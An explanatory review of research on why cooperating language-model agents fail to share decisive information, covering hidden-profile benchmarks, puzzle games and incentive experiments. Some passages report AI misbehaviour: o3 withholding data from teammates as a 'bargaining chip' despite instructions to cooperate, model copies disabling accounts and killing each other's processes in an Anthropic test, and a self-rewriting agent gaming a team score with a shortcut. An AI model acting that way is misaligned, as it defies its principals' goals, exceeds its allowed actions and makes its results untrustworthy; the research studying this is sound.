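Performance also fell most for provide-only agents when the puzzles grew. Peng and colleagues tested the same Llama 3.1 models on games with seven or eight objects, more than in any training game. Without the verifier, provide-only agents solved 11.5%, seek-only agents 30.0% and provide-and-seek agents 31.0%. The message count predicts this direction, since each player holds more rules, but the models also had more to keep track of.

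Newer agents send unnecessary messages too. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave every agent on a programming team a tool for messaging the others. In one setup, 84% of messages went from workers to the team's lead. Most were status reports, although the lead already received the outcome of each worker's task. Teams that communicated more did not earn higher scores.

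### How silent agents succeeded

The best scores in the table came from agents that never spoke. Llama 3.1 without written reasoning solved 84.7% of games, and Llama 3 solved 81.3%. These agents guessed repeatedly. Because the game rejects wrong placements, an agent can keep trying bins until one works.

Players lose little by guessing in this game. An object has four possible bins, so if nobody knows anything about it, the players waste 1.5 moves on average before they find the right one. A question and its answer take two moves, so asking uses more moves than blind guessing wastes. Telling takes one move, so it saves only half a move on average compared with guessing. A successful placement also shows both players where the object belongs, and refusals narrow the options (a later section covers how agents learn from rejected moves).

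The silent agents did not understand the rules much better than the others. In 27% of their actions, they made mistakes that they could have avoided by applying known rules, compared with 28% for provide-and-seek agents. Peng and colleagues think the Llama models had memorised sequences of moves that were likely to work. Qwen2.5 did not do this and solved only 34.7% of games in silence. Llama 3.1's success rate dropped to 38.3% when it wrote out its reasoning.

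Silent play took about twice as many moves as the best solution, and it depends on mistakes being harmless. It would be a poor strategy for two robots handling glassware, because a wrong placement could break it.

### Playing with people

Peng and colleagues also had 30 people play 12 games each with versions of Llama 3.1, all using the verifier. The games had four, six or eight objects, and the players didn't know which version they were playing with.

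| Agent's setting | Success | Average moves per game |
|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | 92.2% | 19.0 |
| Silent | 91.1% | 18.8 |
| Seek only | 87.8% | 19.1 |
| Provide only | 77.8% | 22.1 |

By these figures, the silent agent did as well as the one that could both provide and seek information, but the two used their moves differently. The silent agent had 3.64 rejected placements per game. The provide-and-seek agent had 1.92 and sent about 1.9 messages, so each message in effect replaced roughly one rejected placement.

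People reported the most confusion with the silent agent and the least with the provide-and-seek agent, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.045). They sent the silent agent about three messages per game, as many as they sent the provide-and-seek agent, even though the silent agent never replied.

The provide-only agent did worst, mainly because of the largest puzzles. With eight objects, it and its human partner succeeded in only 46.7% of games.

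### Partners with different ways of speaking

In the self-play games, both agents had the same abilities. Peng and colleagues also paired agents from different settings, all with the verifier. Two provide-and-seek agents had solved 89.3% of games. A provide-and-seek agent solved 78.7% with either a seek-only or a silent partner, and 67.3% with a provide-only partner.

The worst pair, at 41.0%, was a provide-only agent with a seek-only agent. The seek-only agent may share its rules only when its partner asks, and its partner can't ask, so the provide-only agent never learns those rules and has to guess. The provide-only agent can still share its own rules, but solving the puzzle requires both players' rules.

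An agent can learn a fact from its partner if the partner can volunteer it, or if the agent can ask and the partner can answer, but the pair must also do one of these. A provide-and-seek agent can get every rule from a seek-only partner by asking, yet this pair did worse than two seek-only agents, which solved 82.7%. One possible reason is that provide-and-seek agents rarely ask. They learned from games in which the partner could volunteer facts, so they may wait for information that a seek-only partner isn't allowed to volunteer.

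### When each partner needs everything the other knows

In some tasks, a player needs everything its partner knows, so asking for one fact at a time is pointless. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) uses a puzzle of this kind. One agent sees a row of shapes in the correct order but without their colours, while the other sees the correct colour for each shape but in a scrambled order. Each has to produce the full answer. On every turn, both agents send a message and edit their own answers, and they have two turns for each piece in the puzzle.

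One complete message in each direction is enough for a puzzle of any size. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.0 shared everything at once, usually finished in two turns, and solved every puzzle from 3 to 20 pieces. The other models tended to exchange one piece of information at a time, if they shared anything. When both agents learned which answers were right after each turn, GPT-4o solved 80% of five-piece puzzles but only 16.7% of twenty-piece ones, and Claude 3.5 fell from 83.3% to 16.7%.

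GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2-11B tended to ignore their partner's messages and solved none of the puzzles. In one sample dialogue, two Llama agents kept repeating themselves. Yet when a single agent received all the information, both models solved at least 80% of the puzzles at every size tested, so the difficulty was in communication.

Asking went wrong in a sample exchange that Cadet and colleagues include in a prompt. The agent with the scrambled order asked its partner to confirm the order of the shapes, but included its own incorrect order in the question. The partner knew the right order but didn't correct the mistake. It thanked the agent for confirming the order and asked about the colours.

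Cadet and colleagues also varied the feedback that agents received after each turn. The table shows how many five-piece puzzles three models solved, out of 30:

| Feedback to each agent | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 | 20 |
| Whether its own answer is right | 28 | 14 | 22 |
| Which positions in its own answer are wrong | 30 | 19 | 26 |
| Whether both answers are right, as a single verdict | 27 | 12 | 22 |
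| Whether each of the two answers is right | 27 | 24 | 25 |
| Which positions in each answer are wrong | 29 | 17 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 did much worse with the most detailed joint feedback than with no feedback at all, even though this feedback shows an agent where its partner still needs help, which should guide what it tells the partner. Cadet and colleagues attribute the result to too much information with too little context. For instance, an agent learns that its partner's third position is wrong but can't see what the partner has put there. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did well with the same feedback.

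### Who should open

Ben should speak first if he has only a few facts, if Ada will need most of them, or if he can see that she is about to make a mistake. Ada should ask first if he has many facts and she needs only a few that she can name. If he can fit everything into one short message that she can easily use, he should send it without waiting for her to ask.

Often, though, each partner has facts the other needs. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues gave two language models the same 6×6 maze, with about half the squares hidden from each. The models had to agree on every move. The score measured how far along the route they got, with 1 for reaching the goal. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did.

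In the sample from Davidson and colleagues, o3 used its opening message both to share information and to ask for it. It set out a coordinate system, gave the starting position, requested the missing squares and suggested what to do next. In its own opening, gpt-4.1-mini explained the map symbols but didn't clearly say where the start was. When o3 had to reply to an opening like this, it partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models that played the rest of the game without o3. It had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't simply have given them the route.

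Later questions can't easily make up for a weak opening, because many models gain little from a longer conversation. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models a fixed number of tokens to divide over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, one agent summarises what it knows and the other answers. More turns leave room for questions, but the agents could still send the same summary in pieces, so extra turns should not lower their scores.

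In most of the games, though, extra turns did not help. When one agent had to identify the picture its partner was describing, scores got worse, mainly because the agents stopped too early. In one of these games, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of the sixteen available turns on average. People did about as well as the models while using fewer tokens, and their conversations were more coherent.

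## Why do agents who share a goal leave decisive facts unsaid?

In the examples so far, an agent that lacked a fact usually knew that it did. Ada can't see Ben's walls and knows that he can, and the agent with an error code knows that its partner has the manual. But team members may not realise that they have different information. If each one assumes that the others see what it sees, none of them will think to share what they know or ask what the others know.

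Agents that do know about the difference may keep quiet for other reasons. Some language models treat a fact as something to trade, even with teammates. Others never learn the decisive fact, because finding it out would mean giving up a reward for their own work. (Silence can also help a team, as the next section explains.)

### Hidden profiles

A *hidden profile* is a group task in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts. Stasser and Titus introduced the idea in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985).

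Suppose four managers are choosing between two job candidates, Kim and Lee. Lee has two strengths, and all four managers know both. Kim has four strengths, but each manager knows only one, and each knows a different one. Every manager therefore counts two strengths for Lee and one for Kim, although Kim has more. When they compare preferences, they all prefer Lee, and this agreement seems like a good reason to stop talking.

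Private facts are also less likely to come up by chance. If each manager mentions any given fact with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, but a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. All four of Kim's strengths then come up less than 1% of the time. Even if each manager mentions 90% of what they know, this rises only to 66%. With seven managers and seven private strengths, it falls to 48%.

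Experiments with people show the same bias. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis of 25 years of this research by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012). Groups whose members each had only some of the facts discussed information that all members had much more than information that only one member had. They also found the right answer significantly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

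*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether a language model could help human groups choose the right candidate in a hidden profile. Groups revealed an average of 1.7 private facts about that candidate without help, 2.3 when the model facilitated the group as a whole, and 1.9 when it facilitated individual members. Groups with individual facilitation spent less of their discussion restating what everyone knew, but they did not reveal significantly more of these private facts than unaided groups, so cutting repetition isn't enough to bring them out.

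### The evacuation task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of hidden profiles for language models. In one task, four community leaders have to choose where to evacuate their village. All four know the facts in the second column, and each knows one of the private clues.

| Destination | What everyone knows | Private clues | Pooled conclusion |
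|---|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and the hotels have supplies | The river is just below the bridge (agent 1). A dam upstream is about to release water (agent 2) | The bridge will flood |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and the town offers shelter and volunteers | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel (agent 3). A massive fire is blocking the truck (agent 4) | The tunnel is impassable |
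| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school lacks privacy | None | The driveway is open |

North Hill is the only safe choice, but it looks worst to every agent. No clue is decisive by itself. If the river is just below the level of the bridge, the bridge is still usable unless somebody opens a dam, and a fire around a truck matters little to an agent that doesn't know where the truck was going. An agent therefore can't tell that its clue is important until it hears another agent's clue.

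An agent also can't tell which of its eight facts are private, because nobody has told the agents that their information differs. They don't know what belongs to their *common ground*, the knowledge that partners share and know they share.

Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to people and to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The people worked in 24 groups of four and had 15 minutes to chat. Each earned a dollar for a right answer and another if the whole group was right. The table shows how many individual members chose correctly.

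| Group members | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. Although the model used a full set of facts better than people did, it was worse at assembling one.

### One agent with all the facts beats the group

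HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more. Of those 200, they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own facts. This filter guarantees that GPT-4.1 does badly before discussion and well with full information, but it doesn't determine how well GPT-4.1 does after discussion.

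Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, all from 2025 or earlier, 30.1% of agents chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. The groups did no better than random guessing among three options, and nearly all the tasks have at least three.

Of the models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% alone with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in a group than alone. Neither a model's size nor its score with full information reliably predicted how well its groups did.

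### Do the agents fail to share facts or to use them?

A group can fail because its members never share their private facts or because they can't combine them. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues added all of an agent's information to its first message on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them.

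Summarising the discussion, which can't add clues that nobody has mentioned, helped less. When an extra agent summarised everything disclosed after each round, GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3%.

An obvious objection is that the test is unfair, because a sensible agent that doesn't know its information is special has no reason to announce it. Li and colleagues checked this by changing the instructions to GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that they also gave to people:

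| Instructions to the group | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23.3% |
| Reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Your information differs from that of others | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |

The objection is partly right, but telling the agents that they held different information closed only about a quarter of the gap between their score and the 73.3% that one agent scored with all the facts. Telling them to share everything closed nearly half. A general appeal to cooperate made almost no difference, as one would expect if the agents already meant to cooperate but didn't see what this required.

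Short messages may explain part of the remaining gap. The standard prompt sets a limit of one or two sentences per message, and an agent in the evacuation task has eight facts. Even an agent willing to share them may have to choose which to mention, and it may choose the ones that support the leading option.

More discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% with 5 rounds, 23.3% with 15 and 13.3% with 20, although these averages are too uncertain to show that the last 5 rounds lowered the score. Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised scores by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The result for each group size other than four is based on only five to seven tasks, but the overall pattern agrees with the arithmetic about the managers.

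Groups can also break an early consensus by assigning a member to disagree, but the effect depends on the model. Making one of four agents adversarial raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%. On the same tasks, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently because the Gemini groups were already sharing information well.

In the transcripts, agents in the better groups said so when they learned something new. One told another, "Your point about the dam is new to me." A remark like this shows that the agents have different facts, and the others can then look for more. Agents in the weaker groups agreed on a destination before they had shared their private clues.

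An agent may also work out the right answer and still go along with the group. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a way to detect this. In each round, an agent privately records its genuine best answer. It also publishes an answer and can share a document. If the private answer is right and the published one is wrong, the agent has withheld its disagreement. As the title indicates, groups gain less from discussion when this happens.

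### Asking for a reason to doubt the favourite

Li and colleagues then tried a short communication protocol. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

| Model | Ordinary discussion, 18 tasks | With the protocol, same 18 tasks | Ordinary discussion, all 65 tasks |
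|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | about 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | 39.4% |

The researchers picked 15 of the 18 tasks at random, so it is odd that ordinary discussion did so much worse on the 18 than on the whole benchmark. The last column may be a fairer baseline. Its figure for GPT-4.1 combines the results for groups of three and four. The protocol still helps against that baseline, but the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks from 55 points to 18.

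The protocol probably works by changing which facts agents choose. In the evacuation task, an agent could state at most four of its eight facts in two rounds. If agents picked facts at random, each would state its private clue half the time, and all four clues would be stated only 6% of the time. But an agent that has to argue against the favourite will look for facts that count against it, and these are mostly private. An agent that avoids repeating others will also soon run out of facts the others also have.

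Babu and colleagues went further with Consilience, a program that manages the discussion. It has no facts of its own and doesn't answer the question. In each round:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The program scores the discussion for uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length and premature agreement.
3. It chooses one of four requests. An agent may have to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or speak up after having said little.
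4. It chooses the speaker. Requests to challenge or explain go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average, and requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least.

The simplest version uses fixed thresholds to choose in step 3. It averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 open-weight models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. It also beat a single agent that had all the facts for 11 of the 12 models, and its average across all 12 was 13 points higher. One explanation is that a model can overlook a fact in a long list but is less likely to miss it when a partner uses it in an argument.

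Before committing to a request, Consilience also tries every alternative and compares the resulting discussions. Babu and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the program's original choice falls short of the best alternative by no more than a set margin. The proof doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the margin applies only to the discussion score in step 2 and to one round at a time. Trying the alternatives doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the same simple version averaged 84% without this step on a slightly larger set of models.

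Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the requests directed at quiet agents, and it also fell substantially when they removed the requests for new facts. Asking for facts nobody has shared does hint that such facts exist, which agents in HiddenBench aren't normally told. But GPT-4.1 gained only 13 points from being told this outright, so the hint is unlikely to account for a 57-point gain.

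### Newer models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model in the Consilience tests, scored 95.4% when working alone with all the facts, but 43.1% when agents took turns. It solved every task when the program managed the discussion. So newer models can have the same weakness and benefit from the same kind of remedy.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a hidden-profile test of its own models. Groups of four agents considered two options, such as two people to hire or two properties to buy, and then voted for one. Each model played 400 times. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

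Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong answer and discussion did too little to correct this. Mythos 5 had largely overcome the problem but still scored lower than it did with full information. Anthropic reports that performance rises with model intelligence, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that stronger models weren't reliably better. Both could be true if the improvement comes mainly among the strongest models, as the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests.

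To succeed in this test, the agent with the decisive fact has to recognise it and share it, and then the others have to believe it over an apparent consensus. Anthropic's scores don't show which step failed. Always trusting a lone dissenter would make the second step easier but leave the group open to deception. In another test, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and the reports overlapped enough for the agent to detect the liar. Mythos 5 kept making about 85% of its decisions correctly as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

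### Information as a bargaining chip

In a hidden profile, agents may not realise that their partners need anything. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that rules out this explanation. Ten copies of a model play the staff of a company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own set of the 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who has what.

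An agent may send any number of requests, replies and finished tasks each turn. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and maximize the system's overall revenue.

The best strategy is for an agent to ask for every piece it lacks, send every piece that others ask for and submit each task as soon as it can. A request and its reply take one round, and the agent submits the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204, which the researchers used as the ceiling.

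OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of it, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. Across eight models, all released in 2025, general capability as measured by a public leaderboard had almost no correlation with the result.

### Unwilling or unable?

A team can score badly because its members won't send information or because they don't ask for it properly. Yadav and colleagues told these apart by automating one side of the exchange:

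- With *automated requests*, a program asks for every missing piece, and the model decides whether to reply. A low score suggests that the model is withholding information.
- With *automated replies*, a program truthfully answers every request, and the model only has to ask and submit. A low score means that the model can't do its own part of the work.

The table gives each score as a percentage of the ceiling.

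| Model | Normal play | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash replied readily to requests but was bad at making them. By contrast, o3 did almost perfectly when a program answered its requests and very badly when its teammates depended on its replies.

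Each task needs four pieces of information, so even a modest rate of refusal can greatly reduce the number of tasks completed. With automated requests, GPT-5-mini answered 65% of those it received. If each piece arrives independently with probability 0.65, all four arrive only 18% of the time. This is close to the model's actual score, although late replies and pieces with more than one holder complicate the comparison.

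Before acting, the agents wrote notes to themselves. Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not make trading necessary.

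The researchers conclude that o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini deliberately withheld information. This fits o3 best but doesn't fit o3-mini well, since o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests in normal play and only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases. When a program took over its requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% and it began leaving finished tasks unsubmitted. The large number of automatic messages may have overwhelmed it.

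o3 may also have withheld some information because it misunderstood how sending works. In another note, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could "retain what I need". The sender keeps a copy of anything it sends, but the prompt describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, which could suggest that the sender loses it.

### Three remedies

The researchers tried three changes. They spelled out the best strategy in the prompt, paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared (a finished task earned $10,000), or hid the agents' revenues, the public notices and each agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of finished tasks, out of a maximum of 204.

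| Model | No change | Strategy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Revenues and notes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

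The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with o3 having been able but unwilling to share, though it still reached only half the ceiling. GPT-5-mini gained more from clear instructions that spelled out the strategy than from the bonus, so at least part of its problem seems to have been that it didn't connect the general goal with replying. Such instructions are also the easiest remedy to apply, and they helped every model at least a little.

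### Did these agents really share a goal?

Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, and they shared a goal only because they were instructed to maximize total revenue, so this was not strictly a common-payoff game. The prompt also included a list of every agent's revenue, as a company might list its top sellers, and a note that agents can alter a value before sending it, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task.

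In the scheme by Hao and colleagues, no value of α, the weight on an agent's own reward as opposed to the team's, gives the agent a reason to refuse a single request for a piece. Sending a piece leaves the sender's revenue unchanged and raises the team's total, so an agent with any α below 1 should send it, and an agent with α = 1 is indifferent.

Other motives could explain the withholding, however. An agent that wants to rank above its teammates loses by helping them, and an agent that cares only about its own revenue may withhold information until it is offered some in return, if it expects others to bargain. The revenue list could encourage both. When Yadav and colleagues hid it, o3 improved only from 34 tasks to 42, which is within the margin of error, so rivalry over the ranking was probably not its main motive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some models ignore a shared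 goal when each agent is scored separately, but weaker evidence about teams whose members all receive one score.

Anthropic tested newer models in a situation where the agents' goals did conflict. Three copies of a model were each instructed to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. They soon assumed the others were sabotaging them and began to fight back, for example by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. The decisive fact they left unsaid was that each was following legitimate instructions. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained their goals, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

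### When finding out has a price

In the cases so far, some agent already knew the decisive fact. Often an agent must first look for it, for instance by checking a plan or testing code, and the benefit may go to someone else. An agent that does this work itself but receives only part of the gain may do too little of it. Economists call this problem *moral hazard in teams*.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this problem into a game for two agents. Each agent must choose from its own set of several options, one of which is unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. An agent that checks its partner's options loses k and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 for its own work. It can then post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for choosing its best safe option, and both earn another 0.50 if both do so.

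In the standard version, the unsafe option is always the one that looks best, so an agent without a warning is likely to choose it. Assuming that it does, Ada's payoffs are:

| | Ben looks | Ben does his own work |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada looks** | 0.65 − k | −k |
| **Ada does her own work** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When k is below 0.30, both agents do better if they both look than if they both do their own work. But if Ada expects Ben to look, she gains by looking too only when k is below 0.15. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, each would rather leave the looking to the other, and if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had both looked. Even when k is low, Ada does better not to look if she expects Ben not to.

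With k at 0.10, recent models behaved very differently:

| Model | Agent looked | Information reached the partner | Both chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59.0% | 52.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
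| OLMo-7B | 76.9% | 11.2% | 1.2% |

OLMo-7B usually paid to learn the fact and then didn't tell its partner, so the partner gained nothing. Some failures had little to do with cooperation, since more than half of the answers from Muse Spark and Fable 5 broke the game's format rules.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved roughly like an agent that cared about the team's total, and kept looking at prices where a selfish agent would have stopped. It looked 98.9% of the time at a price of 0.15 and 70% of the time at 0.30, where the team as a whole breaks even, but only 4.4% of the time at 0.40. Fable 5 almost stopped looking when the price reached 0.15. These figures come from only 45 episodes per price.

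Malenfant then isolated the effect of incentives. A scripted partner always did its part, which removed any uncertainty about whether looking would make the team succeed. Malenfant varied the model's share of the team's reward and the price of looking. A purely selfish agent should look only if its share is above 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never looked when its share was just below the threshold and always looked when it was just above, although looking helped the team in both cases.

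Contrary to what its earlier play would suggest, Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking helped the team but reduced its own payoff. Opus 4.8 looked in 46.3% of such cases. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in some of their explanations they acknowledged the loss and put their partner's safety first. Fable 5's willingness to look depended heavily on how the game was set up, so neither selfishness nor generosity alone explains its play.

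A high team score doesn't prove that the agents found or shared any information. Malenfant used a program that lets a model review its past attempts and scores and rewrite its own instructions. With this program, Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the model almost stopped looking for information. It had learned to treat the best-looking option as unsafe and choose the next best. When Malenfant assigned the unsafe option without regard to how good it looked, success with the new instructions fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% with the original instructions.

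To prevent this shortcut, Malenfant tested candidate instructions on sets of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances could solve them all. An agent earned credit for looking only if the information improved the result by more than it cost in every version of the case. Agents given the resulting instructions kept looking regardless of how Malenfant assigned the unsafe option. Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 reliably found, reported and used the fact, but the smaller models still often failed to act on the warnings they received.

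## When does withholding information serve the team?

Agents who withhold decisive facts usually harm their team, but sometimes a team does better when an agent says less. The simplest reason is that sending a message can use more resources than its benefit justifies. Silence can also help when messages use no resources. Pynadath and Tambe's proof that such messages cannot hurt a team assumes that every agent makes the best use of what it hears, that no opponent is listening, that all the agents want the same result, and that a message can carry everything an agent has seen. If any of these assumptions fails, withholding information may help the team.

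### Listeners who use information badly

A language model may adopt a bad argument that an ideal listener would ignore. If three agents answer a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If two of them instead read the third agent's reasoning and copy its answer, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, present a program that prevents this copying:

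1. Three language models answer the same question without seeing each other's work.
2. The program extracts each final answer and groups the ones that match.
3. It scores each answer, using the models' record on 50 to 114 practice questions.
4. A coordinator, which is also a language model, receives the answers, their supporters and their scores, but not the reasoning behind them. It checks them against the question and gives a final answer.
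5. If the coordinator rejects an answer with very strong support, a fixed rule restores that answer.

An answer's score is R × Σ αρδ(0.5 + c), where the sum runs over the models that gave it. For each model, α is its past reliability, ρ is a penalty for badly formatted output, δ is a discount for models that tend to make the same mistakes, and c is its stated confidence. R measures how often this combination of models has been right.

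Suppose two similar models return 12 and a third returns 15. All have a confidence of 0.5 and tidy output, so those terms equal 1. The similar models each have α = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, and when only those two agree, they are right 30% of the time. The score for 12 is 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.24. If the third model has α = 0.8 and is right 60% of the time when no other model agrees with it, the score for 15 is 0.48, so the third model outweighs the pair.

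The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In a debate, the models read each other's full reasoning and revise their answers, while a majority vote involves no communication. The last column gives the best of the seven other methods that Li, Wei and colleagues tested.

| Task | Debate | Majority vote | DarkForest | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.4 | 71.8 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
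| Programming | 64.0 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| General knowledge | 55.9 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 55.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 35.9 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| Finance | 3.7 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| Law | 57.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

Debate did worse than a silent vote on five of the six tasks, which is good evidence that these models made poor use of each other's messages. DarkForest also used far fewer tokens than methods in which agents exchange long messages. On mathematics it used 4,700 per question, against 13,800 for one such method. The largest reported improvement, 30.7%, is relative. Under a stricter way of marking the finance questions, DarkForest got 34 of 300 right and the next best method got 26.

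It is less clear that limiting what the coordinator sees produced DarkForest's gains. On mathematics, the program scored just as well without a coordinator, and most of its advantage came from weighting the models by their record. In a direct test on the science questions, the program scored 40.0% when the coordinator saw only the summary and 36.7% when it saw all the reasoning. Those percentages don't fit the full set of 198 questions but would fit a sample of 30, in which case the difference is one question.

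The models in these tests were also small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and they had no private facts because each received the whole question. In the evacuation task, by contrast, nearly every agent starts with the wrong destination because it lacks the others' clues. If no agent has given the right answer, weighting their independent answers cannot recover it.

### Opponents who overhear

In the board game The Chameleon, all players see the same list of words, and all of them know which word is the secret except one randomly chosen player, the chameleon. Each player says one word as a hint, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The others win only if they identify the chameleon and the chameleon then fails to guess the secret word.

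A hint therefore has to convince allies that the speaker knows the word without revealing it to the chameleon. If the list is of fruit and the secret is "lemon", the hint "yellow" fits the secret but also fits "banana". "Sour" would convince the allies more, but it would also help the chameleon more.

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, calculated the team's chance of winning at two extremes. At one, the team gives the same hint whatever the secret word is. With N players and K words, the vote is then a blind guess that is right with probability 1/N, and the chameleon guesses the wrong word with probability (K − 1)/K. The team needs both to happen, so it wins with probability (K − 1)/(NK), which is 23% with four players and 16 words.

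If the hints vary a little with the secret, the team's chance of winning is at most

1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K),

where α limits how much the distribution of hints can differ between any two secret words. This limit is 25% when α is zero and about 31% when α is 0.1. At the other extreme, if every word has its own distinctive hints, the chameleon can always work out the secret. For strategies close to that extreme, the team's chance of winning falls exponentially as the number of players grows, because each additional hint is more evidence for the chameleon.

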